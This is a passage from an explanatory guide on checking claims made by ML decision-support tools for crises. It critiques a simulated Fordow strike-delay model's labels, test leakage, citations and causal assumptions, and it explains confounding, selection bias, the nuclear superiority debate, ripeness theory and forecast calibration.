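Meng reports a mean absolute error of 4.17 days, which is the average gap between the model's answer and the label, whether the answer was too high or too low. Because Meng trained and tested the model on the same simulated dataset, with no real delays for comparison, the figure measures how closely the model reproduces the simulator and the judgements built into the labels.

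Suppose the label for the June attack is 150 days and the network predicts 154. The measured error is four days. If Fordow was still out of action when the new war began, the true error was at least 97 days, but the published score would be the same.

Readers need to know how much the labels vary to judge whether an error of 4.17 days is a good match to the simulator. If the labels were spread evenly between 45 and 365 days, a program that always answered 205 would be wrong by 80 days on average, and an error of 4.17 days would be impressive. If nearly all of them fell within the same fortnight, a program that always answered with the middle of that fortnight would do about as well as Meng's network.

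Meng also reports that repeated simulations of one configuration differed by less than 3 per cent, and treats this as a sign that the labels are reliable. This shows that the simulations are repeatable, but not that the labels are valid, because a simulation can give the same wrong answer each time.

The two kinds of error combine as follows:

average squared error = (average result − true value)² + (standard deviation of the results)²

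If a simulated delay is 150 days with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, or 4.5 days, and the true delay was 251 days, the typical error is √(101² + 4.5²), or 101.1 days. If Meng had removed all variation between runs, the error would have fallen only to 101 days.

GEANT4 uses random numbers, so its results vary less as the user simulates more particles. A small spread can therefore result simply from more computing time, as it can in repeated runs of a crisis game. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a measured spread of 3 per cent in five runs is compatible with a true spread of just under 2 per cent to almost 9 per cent.

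### How repeated runs can leak into the test

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model before the test. Repeated simulations make it very easy to cause by accident.

A developer who runs each of 112 configurations five times has 560 results. If the developer shuffles them, trains the network on 80 per cent and tests it on the rest, practically every test result will have a near-copy in the training set, with the same inputs and an answer within a few per cent. Each result has four such near-copies, and the chance that all four also land in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or one in 600.

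A program with no model of bombs or buildings could do very well on such a test. In the 150-day configuration, where the spread is 4.5 days, a program that looked up the other four runs and returned their average would miss the fifth by about four days, which is close to Meng's 4.17. This does not prove that Meng's score arose this way. Meng's account of the experiments leaves out how the runs were divided between training and testing, and the phrase "full-sample test set" could mean that the test included the training data.

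The remedy is to split the data by configuration, so that all five runs of each configuration end up on the same side of the split. A harder test would hold back every configuration with a particular kind of ground. A buyer who wants to use the model for a different site needs the hardest test, where the developer holds back a whole site.

The developer has to set the test cases aside before training any component, because dividing the data correctly at the last stage may not be enough. The surrogate model supplies the damage index that the graph network uses. If Meng trained the surrogate on all 112 configurations first, that index could carry information from the test cases into the graph network.

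Experts can cause leakage too. Meng calibrated the labels partly by expert scoring and partly by "a posteriori counterfactual inference", which resembles the model's own task. If the experts saw the model's predictions before they adjusted the labels, they may have moved the labels closer to those predictions. The developer can prevent this by freezing and dating the labels before the first training run.

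### The cited standards and software

Meng repeatedly refers to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A busy official could easily conclude that NIST had approved the model, or at least its method, so it is worth checking what those standards cover.

SP 800-160 is a guide to systems security engineering, which means building security into a system from the first requirements to retirement. Meng cites it for the 3 per cent limit on variation between runs and claims over 95 per cent conformance with its "repeatability audit framework". The guide contains neither the limit nor the framework, and following it would not ensure that a system gives correct answers.

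The other main citation, SP 800-207, appears in the reference list under two titles. The correct one is *Zero Trust Architecture*, a document that explains how to protect a computer network by checking every request for access, including those from inside the network. The other is *Technical Guide for Modeling and Simulation Quality*, but NIST has published nothing with that title and number. Meng relies on SP 800-207 for the quality of the simulation, which matches only the incorrect title.

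GEANT4 is a real and respected program that began at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It calculates how particles such as electrons, protons and neutrons travel through matter, and researchers use it to design detectors and study radiation doses in patients. Meng used it for "ballistic modelling" and the loading from explosions. The bombs that fell on Fordow were conventional, and GEANT4 doesn't model chemical explosions or how rock breaks. COMSOL is more flexible and can calculate heat and stress in solid structures. Its results depend on the equations and material properties the user enters, so a reviewer needs the model files as well as the program's name.

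Readers can spot some errors without knowing anything about software. Meng refers several times to a reactor at Fordow, but Fordow is an enrichment plant and has no reactor. The IAEA stated in June 2025 that Iran's research and power reactors had not been targets. Meng also cites a 1993 US Department of Energy handbook on nuclear physics and reactor theory for the relative importance of the plant's parts, which the handbook is unlikely to cover. Parts of the paper read like a translation, which may explain the word "reactor", and a buyer should give Meng the chance to correct it. Translation would not explain why some references, such as the one for the geological survey of the site, lead only to an organisation's home page.

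### Two sets of improvement figures

The last check on the paper itself is arithmetic. The abstract and the results section give different figures for both measures that Meng uses to compare the model with several rivals. One measure is the mean absolute error. The other, "top-5% accuracy", seems to be the share of the longest delays that a model correctly identifies. The closest rival is ST-GNN, a graph network that does not model the attacker's choices, followed by GCN-LSTM, which processes the graph and the order of events separately.

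| Measure | Abstract | Results section, against ST-GNN | Results section, against GCN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean absolute error | 12.8% | 12.3% | 21.4% |
| Increase in top-5% accuracy | 18.4% | 14.6 points, or 20.2% (from 72.1% to 86.7%) | 20.2 points, or 30.4% (from 66.5% to 86.7%) |

Neither figure in the abstract matches any figure in the results. The gaps are small, and some numbers were probably left over from an earlier draft, but the mismatches suggest that nobody checked the abstract against a final results table. Meng also lists two sets of comparison models within a few pages and reports scores only for the second.

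Percentages can make a small gain look large. Meng's model improved on ST-GNN by 12.3 per cent, which implies that ST-GNN's error was about 4.75 days and the gain was 0.58 days, or 14 hours. The labels cover a range of 320 days and the estimates behind them disagree by months, so a buyer would gain far more from better labels than from an improved network.

The 86.7 per cent accuracy on long delays is also odd. Five per cent of 112 configurations is five or six cases, and no score out of five or six comes to 86.7 per cent. The figure could be an average over several rounds of testing, or Meng may have counted each run as a separate case. If so, the near-copies would make the sample look five times larger than it is.

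### The checks in order

A buyer can work through these checks in order and stop at the first one the developer fails. Each requires a document that a careful developer will already have. On the public evidence, the Fordow delay model fails the second check because its label mixes several quantities.

| Check | Document to ask for | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone outside the project examined the model? | Review reports, the code with its version number, and a list of current users | The developer won't let an independent reviewer run the model |
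| 2. What does the label measure? | A one-page definition with the unit, the starting event and the finishing event | Two people who apply the definition to the same case record different values |
| 3. Where did each label come from? | A table that traces every label to a source, with its date and any later adjustment | A source doesn't contain the figure, or its author couldn't have observed it |
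| 4. What happened in the real cases? | A list of real outcomes, including the unknown and censored ones | The list is empty and the developer still claims to predict real events |
| 5. Can the software simulate this process? | The model files, the list of assumptions, and comparisons with physical experiments | The only evidence is that repeated runs agree |
| 6. Did the test stay separate from the training? | The file that assigns each configuration to training or testing, dated before the first training run | Runs of one configuration appear on both sides |
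| 7. Do the reported scores follow from the results? | The prediction and label for every test case, and the score of a constant guess | The buyer's analyst can't reproduce the headline figures |
| 8. Do the cited standards cover the claim? | The clause number for each requirement, and evidence that the model meets it | The clause doesn't exist or concerns something else |

Some developers will say that the documents are classified, which may be true for a tool of this kind. If so, the buyer can appoint a reviewer who has the necessary clearance and no stake in the sale.

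## Testing claims about cause and effect

A model trained on sound data can predict well and still give wrong answers about what would happen if a leader chose differently. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower level, so a reviewer should identify the level of each claim before examining its evidence.

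### Three questions about one crisis

Suppose a rival has massed troops on a border. The leader can offer private talks (X = 1) or issue a threat (X = 0), and the crisis then ends peacefully (Y = 1) or in fighting (Y = 0).

The association question is how often crises ended peacefully when leaders offered talks:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

An analyst can answer it by counting past cases. The intervention question is how often crises would end peacefully if leaders offered talks whatever the circumstances:

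P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

The "do" means that someone sets X by choice, instead of observing the value it took. The counterfactual question is about a crisis that is already over. The leader issued a threat, fighting broke out, and an adviser wants to know whether talks would have prevented it:

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Y₁ is the outcome the same crisis would have had with talks. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the three levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

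The answers can differ widely, as in an invented record of 100 crises. Half were mild and half were severe, and leaders mostly offered talks in the mild ones.

| Dispute | Peaceful endings after talks | Peaceful endings after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Severe | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

In the bottom row, talks seem to raise the chance of peace by 36 percentage points. The other rows show that they made no difference. Severity is a confounder here, because it affects both the leader's choice and the outcome. If analysts have recorded every confounder, they can estimate the result of an intervention by averaging over the confounders' values. With severity S as the only one,

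P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

This gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60 per cent, for talks and for threats alike.

Even that doesn't show whether a particular crisis would have ended differently under the other choice. If 60 per cent of crises end peacefully with talks and 60 per cent with threats, the choice may never change the outcome. But it could also be that talks would bring peace in every crisis where a threat would fail, and fail in two thirds of the crises where a threat would work.

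A forecast can rely on association alone, as long as leaders keep making decisions as they did before. Recommending an action requires estimating what would happen if leaders took it (an intervention question), and explaining a past crisis usually requires estimating what would have happened under different conditions (a counterfactual question).

### Interventions inside a simulator

A user can set X to any value in a simulator and run the program again, but this intervenes only on the program, so the result shows what follows from the programmers' rules.

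Suppose nobody recorded how severe the disputes were, leaving only the bottom row of the table. One programmer writes a rule under which talks succeed 78 per cent of the time and threats 42 per cent. Another writes a rule under which severity drives both the choice and the outcome. Both programs reproduce the record exactly. When a user sets X by hand, the first program shows a benefit of 36 percentage points from talks and the second shows none. Running the programs more times wouldn't show which is right.

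*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues about structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and chance. For almost all such models, observational data are not enough to determine the results of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates the theorem to say that two models that agree at one level (observational, interventional or counterfactual, from lowest to highest) can still disagree at a higher one.

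Meng uses Pearl's notation throughout the description of the Fordow delay model, and warns that

P(Delay | do(Weapon)) ≠ P(Delay | Weapon)

The warning is correct for historical records, because commanders choose weapons to suit the target. It probably doesn't apply to Meng's training data, which came from simulations. If the modeller chose the configurations and the network's inputs include the ground conditions in each, no hidden judgement connects the weapon to the outcome, and the two sides of the formula should be equal. An ordinary regression could then estimate the weapon's effects in the simulator, but writing "do" in the formula doesn't turn those into effects on a real nuclear programme.

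Simulated interventions are good evidence when someone has checked the program's rules separately. Engineers who have loaded real beams until they bent can reasonably trust a program's answer about a slightly thicker beam. No one has run comparable tests on a rule about when a government decides to rebuild.

### A penalty that shrinks effects

During training, the Fordow delay model minimises its prediction error plus two penalties. Meng intends one of them to keep the model's counterfactual predictions consistent. In simplified notation, it is

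penalty = Σ (f(G, X, W) − f(G, X, W′))²

where f is the predicted delay, G the graph, X now the properties of its points, and W and W′ two different choices by the attacker. The penalty falls to zero when the model predicts the same delay for every choice. Meng wants the model to show whether another option would have been better, but the penalty rewards it for treating all options as equal.

The simplest case has two options, with true delays of 60 and 180 days. Let a and b be the model's predictions for them and λ the weight on the penalty. If the squared errors are added up, the model minimises

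(a − 60)² + (b − 180)² + λ(a − b)²

At the minimum, the slope in each direction is zero:

(a − 60) + λ(a − b) = 0

(b − 180) − λ(a − b) = 0

Adding the two equations gives a + b = 240, so the average prediction is right. Subtracting the first from the second gives

b − a = 120 / (1 + 2λ)

With λ = 1, the predictions are 100 and 140 days. The estimated effect is therefore 40 days instead of 120, even though both labels were correct and the model could have fit them exactly.

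Meng's printed version shrinks the gap more, because its first term is an average over cases while the penalty is a sum. For two options the gap becomes 120 / (1 + 4λ), which is 24 days when λ = 1. For n options against the same target, with each pair counted once, every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 + λn². With ten options and λ = 1, 120 days would become about 1.2. A tiny λ would do little harm, but Meng gives no value for it, so outsiders can't work out how much the actual model shrinks its effects.

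The problem is worse when only one option has a label. This is normal in historical data, because a government makes one choice and never learns the result of the other. The model can then match the 60-day label exactly and predict 60 days for the alternative too. Both terms are then zero, so any positive λ leads to an estimated effect of zero.

In the two-option example, the fitted figures still rank the options correctly, but the size of the effect matters when options differ in cost or risk. For example, a leader might accept the risks of the longer delay only if it gained at least 90 days. That leader would accept them based on the true figures but refuse based on the fitted ones.

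When Meng replaced one weapon with another in the simulations, the model's predicted delay stayed within ±12 per cent, compared with ±23 per cent for ST-GNN and ±28 per cent for GCN-LSTM, the two closest rivals. Meng calls the smaller range significantly better. But if the substitution really changed the delay by 25 per cent, a model that predicted a 12 per cent change would miss about half the effect. In the same passage, Meng reports that one substitution lowered a delay score from 0.82 to 0.57, a fall of 30 per cent, which is well outside the ±12 per cent range. The ranges may measure scatter between repeated runs, in which case smaller would be better, but Meng describes them as changes under substitution. Meng also simulated the substitute attacks and could easily have printed the simulated change beside the predicted one.

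A penalty of this form is legitimate when two inputs should produce the same answer, such as descriptions of one crisis in miles and in kilometres, or lists of the same ships in a different order. It can also reasonably guard against noisy data, provided the developer chooses λ by testing on held-back cases and reports how much the penalty shrinks effects of known size. If independent evidence puts the difference between two choices at Δ days, the developer can instead use (f(G, X, W) − f(G, X, W′) − Δ)², which is smallest when the model's output matches that difference.

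### Does the whole effect pass through damage?

Meng calculates the effect of an attack by way of the damage it does. In slightly tidier notation, the formula is

P(Delay | do(Weapon)) = Σ P(Damage = r | do(Weapon)) × P(Delay | Damage = r)

where the sum covers every level of damage r. It first asks how likely each level of damage is under the chosen attack, and then how long the delay tends to be at that level. The result is a range of delays for one choice. To get an effect, an analyst has to compare the results for two choices, as Meng does elsewhere in the paper.

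The formula relies on two strong assumptions, that the choice of attack affects the delay only through damage and that no confounder affects both damage and delay. Political resolve to rebuild is a good test of these assumptions because it could easily violate both.

Imagine attacks on plants in many countries, where half of the governments are determined to rebuild and half are hesitant. Determined governments need 60 days after light damage and 90 after heavy damage. Hesitant ones need 180 and 210. Heavy damage therefore adds 30 days in every country. But determined governments also protect their plants better, so only 20 per cent of their plants suffer heavy damage, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The average delays in the record would be

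after heavy damage: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 210 = 186 days

after light damage: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180 = 84 days

The difference is 102 days, more than three times the true effect. If a change of weapon raised the chance of heavy damage by 50 percentage points, the formula would give 51 extra days instead of the true 15.

An attack can also affect the delay by changing a government's resolve, regardless of how much damage it does. A government that was ready to abandon its programme might make rebuilding it a matter of national pride after an attack kills hundreds of civilians. Another might move its work elsewhere after a strike that does no damage. Meng's formula leaves out this effect because it gives the same delay for any two attacks that cause the same damage.

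Meng does mention some of these factors, but puts them in the error term. The model's basic equation is Y = f(G, do(W)) + ε, where ε is a random error with an average of zero. Meng uses ε to cover the target's hidden resilience and the effect of diplomacy on the delay, including a resumption of nuclear negotiations. This assumes that such influences cancel out on average whatever the attacker does. Treating diplomacy as random error is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim about a diplomatic window, which treats diplomacy as a consequence of the delay.

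More simulation would not reveal the problem, because COMSOL doesn't model a government's decisions. If the government's resolve never varies in the simulated data, it can't distort that data, and the formula will seem to work perfectly.

### What attention weights measure

Developers sometimes offer a picture of the model's inner workings as evidence about causes. The Fordow delay model uses attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each piece of information. In the usual design for graphs, each point takes a weighted average of what its neighbours pass to it:

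new value of point i = Σ αᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from neighbour j, and the attention weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. Meng prints a map of these weights, which range from 0.00 to 0.40, and interprets a higher weight as a stronger causal influence. Meng suggests military planners could use the map to set priorities.

A high weight doesn't even show that a neighbour contributes much to the network's prediction. A weight of 0.40 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.04, while a weight of 0.05 on a value of 10 contributes 0.5. And if two neighbours carry the same information, the network can give them weights of 0.40 and 0.00, or 0.20 each, and produce the same prediction, although the two maps of weights would suggest quite different priorities.

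Training also favors weights that improve prediction, whether or not the inputs cause the outcome. A network trained to forecast storms would probably give barometer readings a lot of weight, even though barometers don't cause storms.

Meng's second penalty makes the attention map still harder to interpret. It is meant to keep attention steady along the supposed causal paths, so a stable map is partly a product of the training method. A better check is to change one input, hold the others fixed, and compare the change in the network's prediction with the change in output when the simulator is rerun with the same input. Agreement would show only that the network has captured the simulator's causes.

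### Selection and adaptation in deterrence

Records of real crises show how real governments behaved, but it is hard to infer cause and effect from them. When a threat deters an opponent, there is no event to record. The crises that do occur are also an unrepresentative sample, because states choose whether to enter them.

A small example shows how much this can distort the results. A strong state and an ordinary state each face 100 possible challengers, half of them determined and half opportunistic. The strong state would win 40 per cent of crises against determined challengers and 90 per cent against opportunistic ones. The ordinary state would win 30 and 70 per cent. If every challenger started a crisis, the strong state would win 65 per cent and the ordinary state 50 per cent, so strength would raise the win rate by 15 percentage points.

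Now suppose the opportunists don't challenge the strong state. Its record contains 50 crises, all against determined challengers, and it wins 40 per cent of them. The ordinary state still wins 50 per cent of its 100 crises. A model trained on this record would estimate that strength lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The record omits the main benefit of strength, which is the 50 challenges it prevented. Selection can also make strength look more effective than it is, if strong states start only the crises they expect to win.

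In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) apply an idea from the political scientist James Fearon to nuclear threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour. Opponents usually know about an arsenal before a crisis begins, so those who enter have often already taken it into account. They find that nuclear threats can succeed in two uncommon situations. In one, the state making the threat has a great deal at stake and uses the threat to reveal how much. In the other, the opponent didn't know about the arsenal or didn't expect the threat. A model that averages over all nuclear threats would miss both situations.

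Researchers can also study entry into crises directly. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, a 2023 article, examines whether the nuclear balance affects who starts crises, and its findings are evidence against the view that nuclear superiority brings large benefits. A common statistical correction for selection into crises, developed by the economist James Heckman, models entry and outcome together. It works best with a variable that affects whether a crisis starts but has no direct effect on who wins. Such variables are rare because most things that make a state willing to enter a crisis also affect how hard it will push.

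Opponents also learn from repeated actions. Suppose a tool finds that a rival usually pulls back when patrols double, and the government starts doubling patrols whenever the tool recommends it. The rival may notice that the extra patrols no longer signal serious intent and stop reacting. The original estimate could therefore be wrong for a standing policy even if it was right for a single unexpected use. An evaluator can look for this by comparing early and late responses in a long trial, although a patient opponent might hide its adjustment until a real crisis.

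### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state prevail in a crisis. A tool that advises on nuclear threats necessarily relies on some answer, but the best-known statistical studies have conflicting results.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used data on 52 nuclear crisis dyads, each pairing one state with one opponent. He found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces and for selection into crises. He argues that superiority works through resolve, which he describes in a blog post (Kroenig, 2013) as the relative willingness to risk nuclear war. In his account, a state with less to lose in such a war can push harder.

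In the same issue of *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in the target's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other threats, even after Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for selection.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compares states that have larger nuclear arsenals with states that have smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare threats from nuclear and non-nuclear states. Kroenig also measures victory in a crisis, which a state may achieve by keeping what it has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful compellence. A larger arsenal could help a state stand firm against another nuclear power without helping it extract concessions.

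The blog Duck of Minerva arranged a debate in March 2013. Kroenig opened with objections to Sechser and Fuhrmann's rival study, and they then published a critique of his. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), published on 28 March, answers his objections. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (Kroenig 2013), published a day later, defends his theory.

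A data set can contain fewer independent cases than dyads. If it lists each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, then 52 dyads contain only 26 contests, and when one side's victory is the other's defeat, the second entry adds no information. Several dyads may also come from the same crisis. Kroenig's later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their basic goals, but it also uses 52 dyads, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Interpreting that ratio also requires the underlying success rates. If it compares probabilities, inferior states must succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, but if it compares odds, success rates of 70 per cent for superior states and 18 per cent for inferior states would be enough.

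Other scholars have questioned both Kroenig's statistics and his proposed mechanism. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-examined his results and favour a different explanation, an arsenal's ability to survive an attack. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, Charles Glaser objects to the idea that a state gains leverage because it can kill more people than its opponent. He thinks Kroenig has not overcome the established argument about mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that the case for superiority confuses deterrence with compellence.

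*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that some studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crisis outcomes, while others have found a limited or substantial effect. The article argues persuasively that the studies disagree because nuclear crises don't all work in the same way, so the results depend on which cases researchers include, how they code them and which statistical model they use.

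A developer who trains a tool on only one of these data sets has taken a side in the disagreement between them, perhaps without noticing. The reviewer can ask for a second version trained on the rival data. If the advice changes, the leader should see the advice from both versions and the reason it differs.

### Five tests in order

The developer should first state the effect as the difference in expected outcome between two choices, E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(b)], for a defined group of cases and a fixed period. For example, offering talks instead of issuing a threat might raise the chance of withdrawal within 60 days by 20 percentage points. If the developer has only a forecast of outcomes under the leader's usual choices, it does not support a causal claim.

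The reviewer next examines the developer's *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The missing arrows matter most because each is a claim that one thing has no direct influence on another. The reviewer can ask a few regional specialists to draw their own graphs before they see the developer's. In the Fordow case, a specialist would probably draw arrows from political resolve to both damage and delay, and the developer would have to defend leaving them out. The reviewer can also check the graph's predictions. If the whole effect passes through damage, attacks that cause equal damage should be followed by equal delays on average.

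The third test uses *placebo interventions*, changes that can't affect the outcome. An offer of talks today can't alter the number of border incidents last month, so a method that finds such an effect is measuring something other than the effect of the offer. The reviewer should run many placebos and compare their apparent effects with the claimed one. If 20 out of 100 placebos produce an apparent effect of at least 15 points, a claimed effect of 15 points is weak evidence that the intervention works.

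A model that ignores the leader's choice will pass many placebo tests, so a model must also recover known effects. An independent examiner can create artificial data with true effects of 0, 30 and 120 days, hide a confounder such as resolve in some of the data sets, and give them to the developer without the answers. In the two-option example above, a model with the summed penalty and λ = 1 would estimate these effects as 0, 10 and 40 days. Real experiments are better where they exist. If planners have used a lottery to choose between approved exercises, the developer can estimate the effect from other records and compare that estimate with the lottery's result.

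The last test puts *bounds on hidden confounding*. In the example of the 100 crises, again with severity unrecorded, 50 involved talks, and 39 of those ended peacefully. The other 50 involved threats. If talks had been used in those instead, anywhere from none to all of them might have ended peacefully, so the success rate under a policy of always offering talks lies between 39 and 89 per cent. The same reasoning gives 21 to 71 per cent for threats. The effect of choosing talks could therefore range from −32 to +68 percentage points, so without further assumptions the data don't show whether talks help or hurt.

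Narrower bounds require a judgement about how strong a hidden factor could be. If it changes the outcome by the same amount under both choices,

apparent effect = true effect + γ × δ

where γ is the factor's effect on the outcome and δ is the difference in how common it is between the two groups. In the invented record, mild disputes end peacefully 60 points more often than severe ones, and they make up 80 per cent of the cases with talks but only 20 per cent of those with threats. The bias is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 points, which accounts for the whole apparent benefit. A claimed effect of 20 points would disappear if a hidden factor changed the outcome by 40 points and was 50 points more common in one group. The developer should publish combinations like this one, and regional analysts with no stake in the tool can say whether political resolve could plausibly be that strong.

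## Testing claims about timing

Developers who claim to know the right moment to act may be claiming to predict any of three things: how long a damaged capability will take to recover, how long it will be until a crisis or attack begins, or when an opponent would accept an offer. Success in predicting one is not evidence of success in predicting the others. For example, an engineer could forecast to the week when a bombed plant will reopen without knowing when the country's government will want to negotiate.

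### What counts as an outcome

| Quantity | Starting point | Observed outcome | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a capability recovers | The attack | The date on which inspectors confirm a stated level of output | Recovery at a secret site |
| Time until a crisis or attack | The date of the forecast | The date of the first event that meets a written definition | Attacks that a government planned and called off |
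| Time at which an offer would be accepted | The date on which someone could first make the offer | The reply to an offer with fixed terms | Replies to offers that nobody made |

A warning that an attack is coming can't be proven wrong unless it has a deadline. If leaders act on a warning that has one, they may prevent the attack, and a correct warning will then look wrong. An evaluator can avoid this problem by sealing some of the forecasts so that no official sees them until the deadline has passed.

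Acceptance of an offer is the hardest outcome to assign a date to, because no one can directly observe when a government becomes willing. If a government refuses terms on day 40 and accepts the same terms on day 90, it became willing somewhere in between, provided it changed its mind only once. If it accepts the first offer on day 30, it might have accepted on day 1. The dates of accepted offers can therefore reflect when mediators travelled more than when governments became willing.

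Records of recovery often stop before the plant reopens, as happened at Fordow when the new war began. Suppose analysts follow five bombed plants. Three reopen after 60, 90 and 120 days. Analysts lose sight of the other two on days 100 and 250, while both are still closed. Leaving out these two censored cases gives an average delay of 90 days, which is too low. Counting them as reopened on the day they were last seen gives 124 days, which is still too low because both were closed that day.

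The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each plant for as long as it was in view. At each reopening, it multiplies the share still closed by

1 − (plants that reopen) / (closed plants still in view)

Five plants were in view on day 60, four on day 90 and two on day 120, so the estimated share still closed after day 120 is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30 per cent. The median delay is 120 days. The method assumes that analysts lose sight of plants for reasons unrelated to recovery. If an attacker strikes again because a plant is about to reopen, the quickest recoveries drop out of the record and the estimated delay is too long.

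### The diplomatic window in the Fordow delay model

Meng's diplomatic window is a claim about when negotiation would work, but the model's training labels are all delays to a nuclear programme. To link the two, Meng proposes to predict how long the target will take to recover and then align that timeline with "historical diplomatic response data". A reviewer would first need to see those data.

Meng attributes them to a "DoD Diplomatic Action Archive" dated 2023, which is missing from the paper's reference list. Readers therefore can't check which cases it contains, whether any of them followed an attack on a nuclear site, or how anyone coded the responses. An archive from 2023 could not include a response to the strikes of June 2025. A figure caption also mentions training on real cases, including data from the Iranian nuclear negotiations, but Meng's account of the experiments describes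 only simulated data.

The same caption contains the only threshold for the window. A delay above 3.5 days triggers an "adjustment", but Meng doesn't explain where the number comes from or whether the window then opens, closes or moves. The labels run from 45 to 365 days, so every attack in the data would trigger the adjustment, and the threshold can't help anyone choose between attacks.

It would do no better with short delays, because the model's mean error of 4.17 days is larger than the threshold. Meng also reports a root mean square error of 6.02 days, a measure that gives large misses more weight. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a true delay of one day would produce a prediction above 3.5 days about 34 per cent of the time, and a true delay of six days would produce one below 3.5 days equally often. These error rates are generous to the model, since Meng measured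 its errors on delays of at least 45 days against simulated labels.

Meng may have meant a difference of 3.5 days between two options. The typical error in a difference between two independent predictions is √2 × 6.02, or 8.5 days, so the threshold would still be well below that error. Errors that the two predictions share would cancel out and make the comparison more precise, but the penalty that shrinks differences between options would distort the comparison.

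None of the paper's scores measures diplomatic success. To test the window, Meng would have to publish its opening and closing dates before anyone made an offer, then compare the replies to similar offers made inside and outside the window.

### Ripe moments

Scholars of negotiation have a much older theory of timing. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that serious talks can begin only when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that is painful for both and that neither can win by escalating. Both must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible. If leaders don't recognise the deadlock, the moment isn't ripe, however obvious the deadlock may be to outsiders.

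El Salvador's civil war is one of his examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but failed to dislodge the government. According to Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, the rebels learned that they could not start a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. De Soto thought negotiation became a serious possibility at this point.

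The theory is a poor fit for a model that converts damage into a window. Damage hurts one side, but an attacker who can strike again without losing much is not in a stalemate. Pain can also harden resistance. Zartman cites the American hostage crisis in Iran, where negotiation was impossible as long as the Iranians saw the United States as exerting pressure. A longer delay could therefore bring talks closer or push them further away, and its length alone isn't enough to predict which.

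Critics object that the idea of ripeness is circular, because people call a moment ripe only once talks have followed. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness without knowing what happened next, such as leaders' statements that the conflict has become unbearable. This answers the objection in principle, but he accepts that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will appear, and much of his evidence comes from diplomats who wrote after they knew the result. Diplomats also sometimes disagree about whether a moment was ripe. US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991 and decided that the parties were not yet ready for serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading".

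A defender of the theory can also dismiss talks that begin without a stalemate as merely tactical, and Zartman admits that sincere and tactical talks are hard to tell apart at the outset. A fair test would need two teams. One would rate ripeness each month, using only statements made by then. The other would judge whether any talks were serious, without seeing the ratings. Both teams would have to include the many months in which nothing happened.

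Suppose researchers examine 200 months and find that talks begin in 10 of the 40 months rated ripe and in 2 of the other 160. Those rates, 25 per cent and about 1 per cent, would strongly support the theory. Yet a leader who expected talks to begin in every ripe month would be wrong three times out of four. Later scholars have tried to make the idea easier to test. A summary by the research service GSDRC describes readiness theory, which examines how willing each faction within a state is to negotiate, whereas ripeness theory concentrates on the leader.

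### How to score a forecast

A developer can make a claim about timing testable by giving probabilities for fixed dates, for example a 20 per cent chance that a plant will reopen within 30 days, 45 per cent within 90 and 70 per cent within 180. An evaluator can then calculate a Brier score for each date. The dates should fall within the period for which analysts followed every case, because otherwise the scores would include plants that reopened quickly but omit those that took longer.

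Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, the events it rates at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use to test AI forecasters. They sort the forecasts into ten bands and calculate

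ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in band b − share of events in band b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in the band and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Good calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is well calibrated and can't tell a dangerous week from a quiet one. The evaluator should therefore also calculate

skill = 1 − (tool's Brier score) / (Brier score of the base rate)

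In the earlier example, force follows 10 of 100 public warnings, and the base-rate forecast scores 0.09. Two tools rate the same 20 warnings as riskier than the rest. Force follows 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80.

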